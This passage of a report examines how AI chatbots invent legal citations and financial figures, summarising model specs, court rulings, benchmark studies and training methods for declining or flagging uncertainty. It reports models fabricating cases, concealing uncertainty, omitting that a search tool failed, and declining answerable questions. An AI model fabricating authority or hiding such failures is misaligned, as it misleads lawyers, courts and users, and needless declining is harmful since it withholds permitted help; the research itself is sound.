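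Wen and colleagues also separate three reasons to decline, each with its own threshold that the system's designer sets: the question may have no answer, the model may lack confidence, or the reply may conflict with human values such as safety. The first two matter for fabrication. The first applies when a user asks for a precedent that doesn't exist, and the second when the model is unsure of the page number of a real case. Refusing all legal questions as too risky falls under the third, and a rule against fabrication doesn't require it.

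### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an earlier update, in August, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when a user asks for details of a case that never existed. The same update added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

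In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October text with the previous version and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which OpenAI has since revised several times, turns the general value into instructions. One sentence states that the assistant should ensure that all its factual claims about the world are correct, which, read alone, amounts to a ban on false claims. Under the next sentence, a model without enough confidence should use a tool to find out more, hedge its answer, or explain that it can't give a confident one. OpenAI asked for more caution when the stakes were high, and for a warning whenever the uncertainty would or should change what the user does.

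Some examples in that version resemble the citation problem. One concerns an MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a program computes from a piece of text. Like a docket number, it is useless if slightly wrong. The model could answer from memory for the word "hello", whose hash appears all over the web, but for "gremlin" it was supposed to say it wasn't sure and recommend a tool. OpenAI marked a wrong hash as a violation even with "I believe" in front of it, and as a worse violation without those words.

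By default, OpenAI wanted models to express doubt in everyday phrases such as "I think" and to avoid percentages. That suits conversation, but a lawyer who reads "I think it's *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*" can't tell whether the doubt concerns the name, the court or the existence of the case. A useful flag on a citation has to identify which of these is in doubt.

Users could also override these instructions. The advice on expressing uncertainty was a guideline, the weakest level in the Spec, and the rules on accuracy and lying were user-level principles. Mowshowitz reports that guidelines remain weak defaults in the new version and that users can still explicitly override user-level principles. A user's instruction can make a large difference. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, it almost stopped declining to answer.

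Anthropic relies more on general standards of character. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, to admit when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and to express exactly as much confidence as it has. They want honesty to work almost like a hard constraint (a rule Claude must never break), though they do not make it one. They also warn against excessive caution. Claude should never assume that an unhelpful reply is automatically safe, and giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy counts as a breach of honesty.

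The constitution has no specific rule on invented citations or figures in its section on honesty, and none of its seven hard constraints covers them. Anthropic also gives its models narrower guidelines, which may cover legal advice and the reliability of search results, but does not publish all of them. According to the preface, Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals.

A standard of honesty does not fully cover fabrication, so a developer who trains only for honesty may get a model that still invents cases. A well-calibrated model can honestly state a citation it is 95% sure of, but about one in twenty such citations will be false. A model that guesses a page number and happens to be right has fabricated nothing, but it has shown more confidence than it had. A grader therefore has to check the record to judge fabrication, but also needs to know how confident the model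 was to judge honesty.

### Hard cases

The wording also has to separate fabrications from things that only look like them.

**A moot-court brief with fictional cases.** Askell and Carlsmith distinguish a sincere assertion from a performative one, which both sides know is not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. Invented precedents are performative when a student asks for them for a mock trial. OpenAI reached the same result in 2025 for a user who wanted made-up government statistics for a satirical article, because the user had no reasonable expectation of truth. But many moot-court exercises combine invented facts with real law, so a user who asks for a moot-court brief may not want invented cases. A finished brief can also reach readers who never saw the request. The rule should allow fictional cases only when the user asks for them, and should require the document itself to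 label them as fictional.

When a chatbot writes a template with placeholder figures, the rule should require placeholders that nobody could mistake for real figures. "Revenue: $[amount]" is suitable because it contains no figure and so can't be false. "Revenue: $4.2 million" looks like data, and someone may forget to replace it.

No record supports next year's revenue, so a carelessly worded rule would ban every revenue forecast. The imaginary manufacturer had revenue of $4.2 billion in 2025 and growth of 7.7%. If growth continues at that rate, revenue in 2026 will be about $4.5 billion. The 2025 revenue needs a record, but the growth rate is an assumption. The model should state that assumption and label the result as an estimate. If it instead writes that analysts expect $4.5 billion when no such forecast has been published, the sentence is a fabrication.

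OpenAI gave a similar example in 2025, in which a user asks why one company wanted to buy another. The model should report what sources suggest, present other motives as possibilities, and say that neither company has confirmed anything. Stating a motive as fact was a violation, and so was replying only that it was all speculation.

OpenAI told the model to round numbers it was unsure of, use words such as "about", or give a range. In OpenAI's example, "over 100" extinct species was acceptable and "127" was not. Rounding makes a figure more likely to be right, but it can hide errors that matter. "About $4 billion" fits the manufacturer's revenue in both 2024 ($3.9 billion) and 2025 ($4.2 billion), so the reader can't tell whether the model has confused the years. It also doesn't help someone check whether revenue passed $4.1 billion, as a loan agreement might require. The rule should allow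 the model to round a figure from memory only where the lost precision doesn't affect the reader's decision.

A rule that covers only nonexistent cases would permit citing a real case for a doubtful proposition, as happened with *Blackwell v. Eskin* in the Pennsylvania defamation suit. It could even encourage such errors, because a model penalized only for invented cases can avoid the penalty by citing a real case for the same unsupported claim. But lawyers often disagree in good faith about what a decision supports, so a grader can't always mark the answer right or wrong. The rule could require the model to quote the passage it relies on and to flag any reading that goes beyond those words.

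A rule that covers all five cases might allow the model to give a specific citation, quotation or figure in text that a reader could take as factual only if a record confirms it or its chance of being right exceeds the threshold for that use. Otherwise the model would flag the item or leave it out, and answer the rest of the question. It would also label fiction, placeholders and estimates where they appear. The developer would still have to choose the threshold, which requires a judgment about harm that no wording can settle.

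### Who bears the duty in law

Courts place the duty on the person who files. Castel based his sanctions in *Mata* on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who files a paper in federal court certifies under that rule that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the paper's legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule also covers people without lawyers, and it applies whatever tool the filer used.

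In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association applied lawyers' existing duties of competence, candour to the court and supervision to generative AI. It advised that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task, which is similar in spirit to a penalty that varies with the stakes. In England, the High Court warned in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025) that lawyers who cite fake cases risk referral to their regulator or contempt proceedings.

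Finance works the same way. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States to certify its annual and quarterly reports, so they are responsible for an invented revenue figure even if a chatbot wrote it. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, reminded them in 2024 that its existing rules apply when they use generative AI.

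None of these rules requires chatbot developers to prevent fabrication, though developers are subject to general laws on advertising and on harm to others. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had sold its service as a "robot lawyer". The company had to pay $193,000 and stop claiming without evidence that the service performed like a human lawyer. The order covers the company's claims about its product but does not limit false citations.

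In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court considered whether a developer was liable for a chatbot's fabrication. ChatGPT had told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement, although the suit did not involve him. Walters sued for defamation and lost. The court found that he had not shown negligence, and it gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A general warning like this does not count as flagging, but it helped OpenAI avoid liability.

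## How often current models invent law and financial figures

Published rates of fabrication range from about 1% to over 99%, mostly because researchers gave the models different tasks and counted different things as false. The evidence is better for legal citations than for financial figures. Most independent results describe models from 2025 or earlier. Developers' own tests cover newer models, but the most relevant one pools its results for law, finance and medicine.

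### False citations in drafted court documents

Liu and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to what lawyers and self-represented litigants do with a chatbot. They collected court filings with AI-generated errors, worked out 92 prompts that could have produced them, and gave each prompt to eight ChatGPT models. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025, and each was the default for non-paying ChatGPT users at the time. One prompt describes a plaintiff who says she can't afford the court's filing fees. It lists facts about her household's finances and asks for an objection, supported by relevant cases, to a magistrate judge's recommendation that she be made to pay.

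The eight models produced over 8,000 case citations, about 11 per document. The researchers looked them up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference.

About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

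These rates look very different per filing. If a filing has 12 citations and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false citation is

1 − (1 − 0.0123)¹² ≈ 14% at the GPT-4o rate, and

1 − (1 − 0.0657)¹² ≈ 56% at the GPT-5.1 rate.

Errors probably aren't independent, because a model that lacks good authority for an unusual argument is likely to invent several cases in a row, as ChatGPT did in *Mata*. At the GPT-5.1 rate, a filing with 12 citations contains 0.79 false ones on average. If every filing with false citations had three of them, only about 26% of filings would have any. The 56% figure is therefore better read as an upper estimate for this definition of a false citation.

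The growing number of citations per document adds to the risk. If 1.23% of citations are false, going from 12 to 24 citations raises the chance of at least one false citation from 14% to 26%.

The newer models also chose less famous cases. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times, while the median for GPT-4o went as low as 105. A model should know less about obscure cases, but that doesn't explain the rise in false citations, because GPT-4o releases had both the least-cited cases and the lowest rate of false citations. Something else must have changed by GPT-5.1, but the eight models differ in too many ways for the study to isolate it.

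The series may also have stopped at a model that was worse than those before and after it, GPT-5.1. According to AIgazine, which summarized OpenAI's tests on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations, 1.1% of claims were wrong for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The comparison is loose, because the "Thinking" versions reason at length before answering and Liu and colleagues tested the free default. Still, GPT-5.1 did worse than an earlier model in both sets of results, and the next model did better in OpenAI's tests. The 6.57% figure is now a year old, and OpenAI has since replaced the default model.

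In another respect the rates are too low, because the definition leaves out wrong page references, misquotations and real cases that do not support the point. Another part of the same paper gives some idea of how common the last kind can be. Liu and colleagues took 300 answers from a 2024 study in which older language models had to state the main holding of a case, given only its reference and year. They checked each answer against Westlaw and could confirm only 42, even though the sample favoured answers that the 2024 study had labelled sound. That study had passed 115 of the 300, because it tested whether two answers from the same model agreed, not whether either was right. A model can clearly get the reference right and the law wrong, although the models tested are long out of date and stating a holding from a bare reference is harder than drafting a brief around a case of the model's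 own choosing.

Lawyers make citation errors without AI, so a model's error rate should be compared with theirs, not with zero. In appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, Liu and colleagues came across more than ten typing errors, such as "216 F.3d 659" where the lawyer meant "276 F.3d 659". Their definition, read strictly, would count some of these as false citations. But unlike an invented citation, a mistyped one is usually meant for a real case that the reader can still find, often by changing one digit.

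### Recalling the cases that a court relied on

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, set a much harder task and got much worse results. They built nearly 24,000 test items from 1,000 American court opinions of the past decade and tested 21 models closed-book, from small open models with about a billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini.

In the first task, the model reads a short question from an imaginary lawyer and must name the decisions the real court cited. One question concerns a passenger in New Jersey whose car the police searched without a warrant after a traffic stop. The answer lists more than a dozen references from the court's opinion. In the second task, the question includes a few of the court's citations and the model must supply the rest.

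The score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both precision and completeness:

score = 100 × 2 × matches / (citations the model gave + citations on the court's list)

If the court cited 14 decisions and the model names five, one of which the court cited, the score is 100 × 2/19, or 10.5. No model averaged that high, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on both tasks, with 6.80 and 6.35. Size helped only a little. Llama 3.1 scored 1.47 on the first task with 8 billion parameters and 3.82 with 70 billion. SaulLM-54B, a model with extra training on legal text, scored 3.77.

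The figure that has attracted most attention is Chen and colleagues' "misleading answer rate", the share of answers scoring 40 or less that named a specific case or citation. It was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for the other, GPT-5-mini. The rate covers only failed answers, but most answers to the first two tasks failed. Claude averaged 6.80 on the first task, so at most 17% of its answers can have scored above 40.

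The rate also includes a third task, in which the model reads an anonymized account of a dispute and has to identify the case behind it. The question asks for precedents on similar issues, but only the source case earns full marks. A wrong case still earns two points out of five, or 40 out of 100, and 18 of the 21 models scored between 34 and 44, roughly what a model would get by naming a wrong case every time. GPT-5-mini scored well above that range, at 74. A DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 53 to 42. Legal knowledge is unlikely to explain that result, which suggests a problem with the grading, done by another language model.

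The misleading answer rate is most useful as evidence that the models almost never declined to answer, even though declining would have been the best reply to nearly every question in the first two tasks. This is partly because the instructions told them to act as legal research experts and list the relevant cases directly. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, it nearly stopped declining general questions, and an instruction to list cases probably has a similar effect.

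Chen and colleagues checked this by adding the opposite instruction, telling three open models not to guess and to say when they could not verify a citation. The share of questions declined rose from 0% to 37.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 10.2% to 30.1% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 0% to 1.7% for Mistral 7B. Correct answers were close to zero before and after, so declining every question would have lost almost none of them. Even Llama, which changed the most, named cases in more than 60% of its replies.

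### Why the two legal results are so far apart

Liu and colleagues found that 6.57% of citations were false, while Chen and colleagues found that 94% of failed answers named something specific. These figures measure different things, so they don't conflict.

They also defined failure differently. Suppose a model answers the New Jersey question with five real decisions, all relevant and correctly cited, but only one is on the court's list. Liu and colleagues would find no false citations. Chen and colleagues would give the answer 10.5 points and count it as misleading, although the model fabricated nothing. Chen and colleagues had reviewers sort a sample of the unmatched citations into invented cases, wrong references to real cases, real cases that were beside the point, and real cases that might well be relevant. They don't report counts for these groups, so readers can't convert the misleading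 answer rate into a fabrication rate.

Some correct answers may even count as misses, because American decisions often have more than one citation. The court's list for a New Hampshire question includes "135 S. Ct. 1609", which is *Rodriguez v. United States*. A model that gave only 575 U.S. 348, another citation for the same decision, would get no credit under the paper's matching rule. The researchers also limited most replies to 400 tokens (a few hundred words), which leaves little room for a long list of authorities.

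Freedom to choose cases also affects how often models invent citations. A model drafting a brief can pick cases it recalls reliably, and move on to another argument if it has no case for the first. In the recall tasks, the list is fixed in advance and includes any minor state decisions the court cited. Those decisions appear least often in a model's training data and are the hardest for it to reconstruct.

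The drafting study is the better guide for a lawyer checking whether a finished draft contains invented cases, within the limits of the study's definition. LegalCiteBench is closer to what happens when a user presses for legal authority on a narrow point and the model can't look it up. Such users often don't know that the model has no good answer to give, and on this evidence the model rarely tells them.

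### Figures from annual reports

Most of the financial evidence, by contrast, concerns models that have been given the accounts. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) used annual reports filed in 2024 by large American companies in the S&P 500 index. They hid one figure in a sentence from the section where management discusses the year's results, then asked the model to restore it. The model could see that section's tables, about 19 on average, and the sentences before and after the gap. An answer had to match the original number and unit, with some allowance for rounding.

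The main test covers 2,406 hidden figures from 453 companies. Zhang and colleagues sorted them by the work involved. Some are lookups of a single cell. Others compare one item across periods, such as revenue growth, or combine two items, such as a profit margin. The rest take several steps or at least three items. These are the results for four of the 16 models:

| Model | Lookup (1,606) | One item across periods (635) | Two items (135) | Several steps (10) |
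|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.0% | 82.6% | 94.1% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 94.0% | 96.3% | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 90.4% | 77.8% | 3 of 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.7% | 40.9% | 53.3% | 1 of 10 |

Zhang and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that accuracy falls systematically as the reasoning gets more complex. GPT-4.1 follows the pattern, but Gemini and Llama did better on two-item calculations than on lookups. The steepest drops are in the last column, which covers only ten questions.

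A smaller test with hand-checked labels adds eight more multi-step questions. Over all 18, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 15 right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 11 and GPT-4.1 got 6. Claude's 11 out of 18 is consistent with a true accuracy from about 36% to 83%. Multi-step calculation was probably harder for these models, but the test can't show by how much.

Lookups also produced far more errors in total than multi-step calculations, because there were so many more of them. GPT-4.1 got about 143 lookups wrong and seven multi-step calculations. Many errors were in the unit, not the number. Gemini gave the right number 97.8% of the time but the right unit only 93.1%. Llama 3.3 70B often wrote, for example, "$150" for "$150 million", and Zhang and colleagues estimate that fixing this error alone would have raised its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%. An analyst would notice that a large company can't have earned $150,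 but could more easily miss a thousand written for a million in a long table.

One of the harder questions shows how a model can get from correct inputs to a figure that no record supports. A property fund had bought 90% of a venture, and the venture had bought a shopping centre called Mohawk Commons for $62.1 million. The hidden figure was the price of the fund's stake, $20.2 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million. They had ignored the mortgage. A table elsewhere in the report gave the company's share of the mortgage debt as $7.2 million and its share of the property as 18.1%, which implies a total mortgage of about $39.8 million. That leaves $22.3 million of the purchase price, and 90% of it is about $20.1 million. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro worked this out. (It landed exactly on $20.2 million because it cut the mortgage to $39.7 million along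 the way.)

FAITH doesn't test whether models decline when they should, because every question in it has an answer. Zhang and colleagues kept a figure only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all agreed that the model being tested could work it out from what it would see. To check this method, financial experts went through 1,124 figures by hand and found that 824 could not be worked out from the tables and text. The three models agreed on 914 of the 1,124. They called 627 unanswerable and were right about 626, and they called 287 answerable and were right about 276. So the leading models of mid-2025 were good at recognizing that a figure was missing when asked directly, at least where all three agreed. The check did not test whether they would point this out when asked for the figure itself.

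These results are over a year old, and newer models would probably do better. They are also little evidence of how models handle closed-book questions, such as a request for a small company's 2019 revenue with no document attached. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier research by Shah and others in which accuracy on past company data varied with company size and time period. That is consistent with the idea that models are weakest on facts they have rarely seen.

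### OpenAI's tests of its newer models

OpenAI publishes results on factual errors in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. One of its tests uses difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, which it calls "high stakes". A second uses prompts typical of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations. A third uses past conversations in which users flagged a factual error. A language model with web access grades the replies, and OpenAI reports both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of replies with at least one error.

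In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three tests compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. Luna cut them by over 60% on the high-stakes prompts and by about 30% on the other two tests.

This followed another large improvement. The blog post *Reading OpenAI's '52% Fewer Hallucinations' Claim* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts. If the two results are comparable, the error rate fell by about 81% over two releases, to 0.475 × 0.4 = 0.19 of its original level. The results may not be comparable, because OpenAI changes its test prompts and graders over time.

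These cuts are hard to translate into a risk for someone filing a brief. A 60% cut could take an error rate from 20% to 8% or from 2% to 0.8%. OpenAI chose the prompts because models are likely to get them wrong, so any error rate on them will be higher than in everyday use. The test also pools three subjects and counts every kind of factual error, so a big improvement on drug doses could hide a small one on case citations.

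As a rough illustration, if the full 81% reduction carried over to legal citations, the rate of false citations would fall from GPT-5.1's 6.57% to about 1.2%, about the same as GPT-4o's rate in mid-2024. A filing with 12 citations would still have about a 14% chance of containing a false one. Someone would have to repeat the Princeton study with current models to find out whether these estimates are close.

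The nearest figures for absolute rates are AIgazine's for ordinary prompts. GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong, and 5.8% of its replies contained at least one major error. The rate per reply is higher because a reply can contain many claims, just as a filing with many citations is more likely to include an invented one.

The choice of baseline also affects the size of the improvement. A month before the August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compared an earlier version of Sol with the full GPT-5.5 instead of GPT-5.5 Instant. On conversations that users had flagged, it found only "slightly fewer factual errors", though Sol was significantly less likely to repeat the specific error a user had reported. The August update reported a 60% cut on the same kind of test. The two findings don't conflict, because they compare different models, but a reader who saw only one would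 get the wrong idea of how fast accuracy was improving.

The July card also reports a test closer to normal use. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and used another model to label the new replies for misbehaviour. From this, OpenAI predicted a 10% fall in concealed uncertainty compared with GPT-5.5. It also mentioned some increases, but dismissed them on the grounds that fabricated facts are very rare overall and that its grader for them is imprecise. The measured rate of fabricated facts therefore seems to have gone up. A small rise in a rare and badly measured behaviour may not be meaningful, but fabricated facts are the category that matters most for this report.

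GPT-6 Astra followed in September. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the flagged conversations but not the high-stakes prompts, so its results can't extend the August comparison. On the flagged conversations, Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the fastest settings with the least reasoning. The Next Web (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%, a cut of about 66%. These figures are probably for the flagged conversations. If so, they come from cases where earlier models had already failed, and the rate in everyday use should be much lower.

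### More knowledge, more searching or more declining

These results don't show why the newer models make fewer errors. A model can improve by knowing more, searching more, or declining to answer more often, and these changes affect users very differently.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. To cut the wrong answers by 60%, it must get only eight wrong. If it learns 12 more facts, it will get 92 right. Searching could produce the same result, but only where the search works and the record is online. Many court opinions and private companies' accounts are available only through paid databases.

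The model could also achieve the same improvement by declining 30 questions, 12 that it would have got wrong and 18 that it would have got right. It then gives 62 right answers and eight wrong ones. The share of replies with an error still falls by 60%, because declining a question doesn't count as an error. But coverage falls to 70%, and the error rate among answers is 8 out of 70, or 11.4%, compared with 8% for the model that learned more.

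Writing less has a similar effect, since a shorter reply contains fewer claims that could be wrong. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, replies from the August version of Sol were about 21% shorter than those from GPT-5.5 Instant. That difference is too small to explain a 60% cut by itself, and Sol's replies were slightly longer on HealthBench Professional, a version of the test based on clinicians' work.

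OpenAI's hallucination results for these models don't include how often the models declined to answer. The August card states that the grader could search the web, but not whether the tested models could. Without both pieces of information, readers can't tell how much each of the three causes contributed to the improvement. This matters to a law firm because a model that has learned to search needs a working database, while one that has learned to decline will leave more of the research to the lawyer.

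The Astra card does include a small test of what happens when a search fails. OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final reply failed to mention this. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. If a legal research tool failed to mention that its database was down, the lawyer would have no warning that the cases in the reply came from the model's memory.

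## Instructions and training on examples of declining

The easiest way to get a model to respond that it has no record of something is to add a sentence or two to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. This requires no training. It works well when the model has documents to answer from, but much less well when it has none, so developers also train models on examples of declining.

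### Telling the model to decline

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, all from 2024 or earlier, with an instruction to decline when the evidence was insufficient. The models were given 50 hand-written questions, ten of each of five kinds. In one kind, the supplied text contained the answer. In three others, the text lacked the answer, covered the right topic but not the point asked about, or contradicted itself. In the fifth, the user demanded a confident reply to an unanswerable question.

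Without the instruction, GPT-3.5-turbo gave unsupported answers to 50% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini to 38% and GPT-4o to 30%. With it, the rates fell to 6%, 0% and 0%, but GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each declined one of the ten answerable questions. With so few questions, the true rate of declining answerable ones could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%. Hintsanen mainly proposed combining the instruction with a software check that blocks poorly supported answers. With both, GPT-3.5-turbo got one more question right, and the totals for the other two models did not change.

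A second test used 100 general questions with no supplied text and counted every answer as a failure. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100, and GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62. The test measures how well the models follow instructions more than how well they can tell what they know, since they could surely have answered some of the questions from memory. A legal research tool with the same instruction might decline to give the citation for *Miranda v. Arizona* whenever its database was down, which would be tolerable for someone preparing a court filing but annoying for a student.

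Li and Gu (2026) got a similar result in *AbstentionOPSD* with newer models that reason before answering. They used 744 questions, some of which lacked a fact needed to answer them. A two-sentence instruction raised the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen3-8B declined from 47.8% to 78.7%. The share of answerable questions it got right fell only from 92.1% to 90.0%.

All these tests give the model a clue that something is missing, but a request for a precedent does not. When Chen and colleagues told three open models not to guess at citations, one still named cases in over 60% of its replies and another in nearly all of them.

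### Training on questions the model gets wrong

The standard training method comes from *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023). A developer asks the model a set of questions with known answers, then replaces the listed answer with "I don't know" for each question the model got wrong. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the edited list, a further round of training that makes it more likely to give the listed reply to each question. For citations, the questions could ask for the references of a few thousand court decisions, with the correct answers taken from a legal database.

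R-Tuning's main version is closer to flagging uncertainty than to declining. It keeps the correct answer in every training example and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the model got the question right. A variant uses "I don't know" instead. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and scored how well the models' confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. On exam questions from subjects left out of training, the largest model scored 77.4, against 67.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. On another set of held-out topics, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6, against 78.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that declining is a general skill that carries over to new tasks.

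Later results are less encouraging. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared a plain instruction, the "I don't know" recipe and CRaFT, their refinement of that recipe. They trained Llama 3 8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA, then tested it on more questions from that set and on Natural Questions, which it had not trained on. The error rates below are the share of answers that were wrong, calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers.

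| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Natural Questions: right | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66.8% | 33.2% | 33.2% | 40.3% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Instruction only | 53.9% | 20.8% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 38.6% | 55.4% |
| "I don't know" training | 45.4% | 13.2% | 22.5% | 17.2% | 25.6% | 59.8% |
| CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 20.0% | 19.0% | 27.5% | 59.1% |

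On TriviaQA, the standard method cut the share of answers that were wrong by a third. It removed 20 wrong answers per 100 questions but also lost 21 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least slightly more harm than a right one does good, which is easily true in a court filing.

The Natural Questions results are worse. The trained model declined 57% of the questions, but the answers it still gave were wrong as often as before, so the training made it decline more without making it better at choosing when. The plain instruction did better on this set and required no training. Training did help an older model, Llama 2 7B, whose error rate among answers fell from 70.7% to 63.0%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that such training mostly improves the answers themselves, not the decisions about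 when to decline.

A model trained to decline can also depend on the instruction used in training. In one experiment in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed that instruction from the test prompts, the model stopped declining altogether. They recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt.

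### Why the labels go stale

The recipe labels each question by whether the model could answer it before training, and the labels stay fixed even though training changes what the model can answer. Zhu and colleagues measured this change by briefly fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well, then retesting it on exam questions. Its chance of answering correctly rose on 69% of the questions where that chance had been below 50%. Some of those rises may have been small, so 69% isn't the share of labels that became false. In the paper's illustration, a model is asked how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United". It first answers one and later gives the correct number, three, but the target answer in the training data is still "I don't know".

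Labels can also conflict from the start. The model correctly places Chicago O'Hare airport in Chicago, so that answer is kept, but it wrongly places Chicago Rockford airport there too, so that question is labeled "I don't know". Because the model represents the two questions almost identically, the opposite labels can teach it to decline both. Court decisions seem prone to the same problem, since two appeals from the same court and year may differ only in the parties' names.

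CRaFT discards the "I don't know" examples on which the model is improving and keeps the remaining ones where the model is least certain. This lowered the error rate in both columns of the table, though only slightly on Natural Questions.

A developer can't reuse the labels for another model either, because each model has different gaps. *KARL* (2026) describes the extensive questioning that each new model requires. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) replaces the split into known and unknown with a score. The score comes from asking the model each question several times, and the strength of training varies with it. Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by grading the model's answers during training.

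### HALT: leaving out part of an answer

When a user asks for a whole brief, the model may get most of it right, so "I don't know" is a poor reply. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) train models to leave out only the parts they can't get right.

The model first drafts an answer to each training question. Software splits the draft into fragments, such as single facts in a biography, steps in a mathematical solution or lines of code. A much larger model, Llama 3 405B, checks the fragments against a reference text. If the fragments are independent, as in a biography, the software deletes the wrong ones. If each fragment builds on the last, the software deletes everything from the first error onwards and writes "Unsure from here". The developer fine-tunes the original model on these edited drafts. To make the model more cautious, the developer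 collects several drafts per question and edits one of the weaker ones.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tried this on Llama 3 8B and 70B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, with Wikipedia biographies, competition mathematics, medical questions and programming problems. The share of correct fragments rose by 15% on average across these tests. They then trained a single cautious Llama 3 70B on all four subjects, and 87% of its fragments were correct, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning.

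According to the abstract, this model also kept 53% of the completeness of ordinary fine-tuning. In absolute terms, its answers contained only 25% of the fragments that a full answer needed, so the ordinary model's answers must have contained about 47%. If the averages applied directly to a question whose full answer needs 100 facts, the ordinary model would give about 47 right facts and 45 wrong ones, and the cautious model 25 right and 4 wrong. Losing 22 right facts to remove 41 wrong ones is a much better trade-off than the whole-answer recipe achieved on TriviaQA, though the models and tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

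A variant of HALT keeps the doubtful fragments but flags them as "Uncertain". For mathematics, medicine and code, the unflagged fragments were about as accurate as HALT's usual output, and the full answers were about as complete as those from ordinary fine-tuning. Franzmeyer and colleagues didn't test the variant on biographies, the closest of the four tasks to listing legal precedents, because a model could add an unlimited number of uncertain statements.

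The study included no legal or financial text, but the same training could teach a model to cite a case without a pincite when the page number is doubtful. The developer would need a legal database to check the fragments, and would have to decide how to treat a brief as a whole. The citations in a brief are independent of each other, but if the model deletes a case, it should also delete any argument that rests on it.

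### Seal: a way to decline inside the training objective

Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model towards the correct next word at every step, whether or not the model had any way of knowing it. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, argue that this teaches models to state facts they don't have. Their method, Seal, adds a special "reject" symbol to the model's vocabulary. When the model's favourite next word is wrong, part of the training target moves from the correct word to the reject symbol:

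share moved = τ × (1 − probability of the correct word / probability of the favourite word)

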